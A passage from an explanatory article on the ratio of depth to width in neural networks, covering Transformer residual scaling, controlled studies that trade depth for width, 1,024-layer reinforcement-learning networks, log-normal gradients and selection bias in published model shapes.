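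Developers have moved the ratio in both directions. Zhipu AI made GLM-4.5 narrower and deeper than Kimi K2 because it found that deeper models reason better, but GLM-5 is wider and has fewer layers than GLM-4.5. Kimi K3 has the same width as K2 and 32 more layers. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) describes increasing depth and width in proportion as a common strategy, and notes that existing theory cannot show that this makes the best use of computation.

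These ratios are close to 0.016, the optimum that Roberts and Yaida's formula gives for a ReLU network with ten outputs, but only by coincidence. The optimum shrinks as the number of outputs grows, and a language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary. For GLM-4.5, which has a vocabulary of 151,552 tokens, the formula gives a ratio of about 0.000002.

### Why 5L/n does not apply

In a plain ReLU network with GLM-4.5's ratio, the logarithm of the squared length would have a variance of $5L/n = 0.09$, so the squared length would vary by about 30% between draws. But Transformers have residual connections, and the gpt-oss model card describes a network that also rescales the stream to a fixed root mean square before each branch. Its feed-forward branches use SwiGLU, which multiplies two weighted sums of the input after passing one of them through a smooth curve. Doubling the input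 of a SwiGLU does not double its output, so the derivation of the layer factors does not apply.

A rough calculation shows what replaces $5L/n$ at initialisation. Because of the rescaling, every branch receives an input of the same size, however long the stream has become. Each branch ends with its own random weight matrix, so its output is a random vector of roughly fixed size, nearly independent of the other branches' outputs. If the entries of each output are Gaussian with variance $v$, the stream after $B$ branches has squared length

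$$\|h_B\|^2 \approx B\,v\,\chi^2_n ,$$

and its relative variance is $2/n$ at any depth. At a width of 5,120, the squared length therefore varies by about 2% between draws instead of 30%. The branches add to the signal, whereas the layers of a plain network multiply it. Derivatives still involve a product over layers, but each new branch changes the stream by a smaller fraction, so their variation depends on depth only through its logarithm.

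The ratio also depends on how one counts depth and width. Each branch contains two weight matrices in sequence, so a signal can pass through four per layer. Counting all four as depth would raise GLM-4.5's ratio from 0.018 to 0.07. The width is ambiguous because GLM-4.5 splits most of its feed-forward branches into small networks called experts, each 1,536 neurons wide, and uses only a few of them for each token.

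### Trading width for depth

A Transformer of depth $L$ and width $n$ has about $12Ln^2$ weights. With the number of weights fixed, halving the width therefore allows four times the depth and multiplies $L/n$ by eight. Several recent studies have varied depth and width in this way.

Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, trained standard Transformers with 16 to 64 layers and about 374 or 778 million parameters, training every shape of a given size on the same amount of text. The table shows the loss on held-out text, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

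| Layers | $L/n$, 374M | Loss, 374M | $L/n$, 778M | Loss, 778M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.013 | 2.422 | 0.009 | 2.260 |
| 24 | 0.023 | 2.420 | 0.016 | 2.244 |
| 32 | 0.036 | 2.440 | 0.024 | 2.247 |
| 48 | 0.063 | 2.454 | 0.044 | 2.264 |
| 64 | 0.100 | 2.496 | 0.067 | 2.279 |

Both sizes did best with 24 layers, and the loss rose as the networks became deeper and narrower. The best shapes have losses too close to rank, because repeating the 24-layer run at 374 million parameters with another random seed changed the loss by 0.006. All of these networks trained to a loss below 10.4, which is what guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens would give, so they differ in final accuracy, not in whether they can be trained.

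Deeper networks were more sensitive to the learning rate. At 778 million parameters, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.0015 lowered the loss by 0.0045 with 16 layers and increased it by 0.0076 with 48. In shorter tests at 374 million parameters, a rate of 0.003 made the 48-layer network diverge. The 64-layer network, which has a higher ratio of depth to width, did worse at 0.003 than at 0.002 but did not diverge.

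*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten residual designs at about 400 million parameters, with the learning rate tuned for each. The networks ranged from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640, which gives depth-to-width ratios from 0.013 to 0.11. With ordinary residual connections and normalisation before each branch, the loss rose from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32.

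Two newer designs did better with more depth. With hyper-connections, which carry several parallel residual streams and learn how to mix them, loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699 over the same range. With full attention residuals, where each layer reads a learned mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718. Both designs were still improving at 70 layers, so the best ratio depends on how the layers are connected. Kimi K3 uses a form of attention residuals that groups layers into blocks and uses fewer computing resources. In *DepthBench*, this block form did best at 20 layers, so these results do not directly support K3's 93 layers.

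One run in this study failed outright when the gradients of a 500-million-parameter network with hyper-connections exploded. The network was the widest and shallowest of its size, with a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.013, so a high ratio was not the cause.

In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) report larger penalties for depth. At about 1 billion parameters, 80 layers of width 1,024 had a loss 0.16 higher than 24 layers of width 1,792. At about 7 billion, 64 layers of width 2,816 had a loss 0.12 higher than 32 layers of width 4,096. They propose a critical depth of about $2.43\ln n$ for width $n$, which would make GPT-3, with 96 layers of width 12,288, about four times too deep. The evidence for this is weak because they trained each network only once, used the same learning rate for every shape, and give the size of the deeper 7-billion-parameter network as both 6.38 billion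 and 7.08 billion parameters.

Another experiment contradicts the proposed critical depth, which is about 15 layers at width 512. At that width, Fahim and Karim measured losses of 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) reports results for standard Transformers of the same width trained on 30 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as Fahim and Karim used. Loss fell with depth, from 3.32 at 16 layers to 3.18 at 32 and 3.06 at 64, where the ratio of depth to width is 0.125. In both experiments the deeper networks also had more parameters.

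A network can also be too shallow. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two language models with 1.01 billion parameters each. The one with 36 layers did consistently better than the wider one with 9. By the formula for the number of weights, their depth-to-width ratios are about 0.024 and 0.003, respectively.

Results on other tasks follow no single pattern. *Falcon Perception* (2026) tested networks of about 300 million parameters that process images and text. The best two, with 42 layers of width 512 (ratio 0.08) and 20 layers of width 768 (ratio 0.03), had nearly equal scores. A network with 54 layers of width 448 did worse than one with 72 layers of width 384, which had a higher ratio. In *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025), networks of 100,000 parameters had about the same loss and accuracy at every shape from 1 layer of width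 125 to 10 layers of width 40, a thirtyfold range of ratios.

### Reinforcement learning with up to 1,024 layers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions to take, usually with networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots with networks of 4 to 1,024 layers. One network, the actor, chose the actions, and two others, which formed the critic, learned to estimate whether an action leads towards a given goal.

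Each robot's score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that it spent near its goal. Going from 4 to 64 layers raised the score from 13 to 649 for a humanoid robot, and from 3 to 159 for the same robot in a maze. In the maze, the score kept rising at 256 and 1,024 layers. Depth also helped more than width. Networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons scored higher than networks with 4 layers of 2,048 in all three tasks used for that comparison.

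The paper gives a width of 256 for the comparison with wider networks but does not state the width of the deepest ones. If that was also 256, the networks with 1,024 layers have a depth-to-width ratio of 4. A plain ReLU network with that ratio would typically lose almost all of its signal. These networks, however, are stacks of 256 residual blocks with four layers each, so at a width of 256 the ratio within a block is 0.016. Every layer also normalises its signal and uses Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. Performance dropped sharply without the normalisation, and extra depth helped less with ReLU than with Swish.

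At 1,024 layers the actor's loss exploded at the start of training, so Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues kept the actor at 512 layers and deepened only the critic. They do not report other widths at this depth, so the failure could come from depth alone or from the ratio of depth to width. The benefit of depth depended on the learning method. Several other algorithms gained little or nothing from it, and deeper networks often did worse when learning from recorded data instead of new trials.

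### Log-normal gradients in trained networks

In 2021, Li and colleagues cited one set of measurements on real networks as agreeing with the log-normal law, but added that nobody had yet made a careful comparison. Chmiel, Ben-Uri and colleagues, who wanted to store gradients with fewer bits, reported these measurements in *Neural gradients are near-lognormal* (2020). They recorded the gradients of the loss with respect to each layer's outputs while training the language model BERT and several image classifiers, including the residual network ResNet18.

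The absolute values of each layer's nonzero gradient entries were pooled, and their distribution function was compared with a fitted one. The largest gap between the two was on average between 0.02 and 0.07 for a log-normal distribution, depending on the network, and between 0.22 and 0.46 for a Gaussian.

The log-normal fit is good, but Chmiel and colleagues fitted single entries within one network during training. The law of Hanin and Nica describes the length of a whole vector for one input over many random initialisations. In an untrained plain ReLU network, the non-zero entries for one input are Gaussian with a common scale, whatever the ratio $L/n$.

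The spread is also far too large for the ratio to explain. Chmiel and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3 to 5.5 in the logarithm of the entries in networks trained on ImageNet. The entries of a plain ReLU network would vary this much only at ratios well above 1, even when pooled over many initialisations. For ResNet18, the sum of reciprocal widths is about 0.015, if a layer's width is the number of inputs to each neuron.

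The more likely explanations come from training. The gradient at the output is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is close to 1 for a badly misclassified image and can be tiny for an easy one, so pooling many images mixes very different scales. Some parts of an image also matter more than others, and the channels of a trained network differ in scale. A product of several such factors looks roughly log-normal at any depth and width. Chmiel and colleagues also found that the spread differed considerably between layers of one network and between data sets, while $L/n$ is the same for every data set.

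### Published networks are the ones that trained

The six ratios in the first table cannot show at which ratios training fails, because developers publish the networks that worked. If a laboratory tried a ratio of 0.1 and abandoned it, the released configuration would list only the ratio it finally chose.

Hardware constraints also keep the ratios low. A processor can compute the neurons of one layer in parallel, but it has to compute the layers one after another. In *DepthBench*, Wang and colleagues found that deeper networks needed more computation and memory and used the hardware less efficiently. *Index SLM Technical Report* notes that the memory for activations grows as $Ln$ while the number of weights grows as $Ln^2$, so a deeper, narrower network with the same number of weights needs more memory. A developer could therefore reasonably choose a ratio of 0.01 even if 0.1 gave the same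 accuracy.

The controlled comparisons are less affected by this selection because they also report the shapes that did worse. Transformers with depth-to-width ratios of 0.1 to 0.2 trained in these studies, so the ratios of published models are not close to a limit on trainability. But researchers choose settings that make their networks train, such as the learning rate, normalisation and gradient clipping, and they mention only a few failed runs. To find where training fails, they would have to fix a grid of depths and widths in advance, try several learning rates and seeds for each shape, and report every run that diverged or stalled. The small-scale tests on MNIST come closer to this design than the experiments with language models do.
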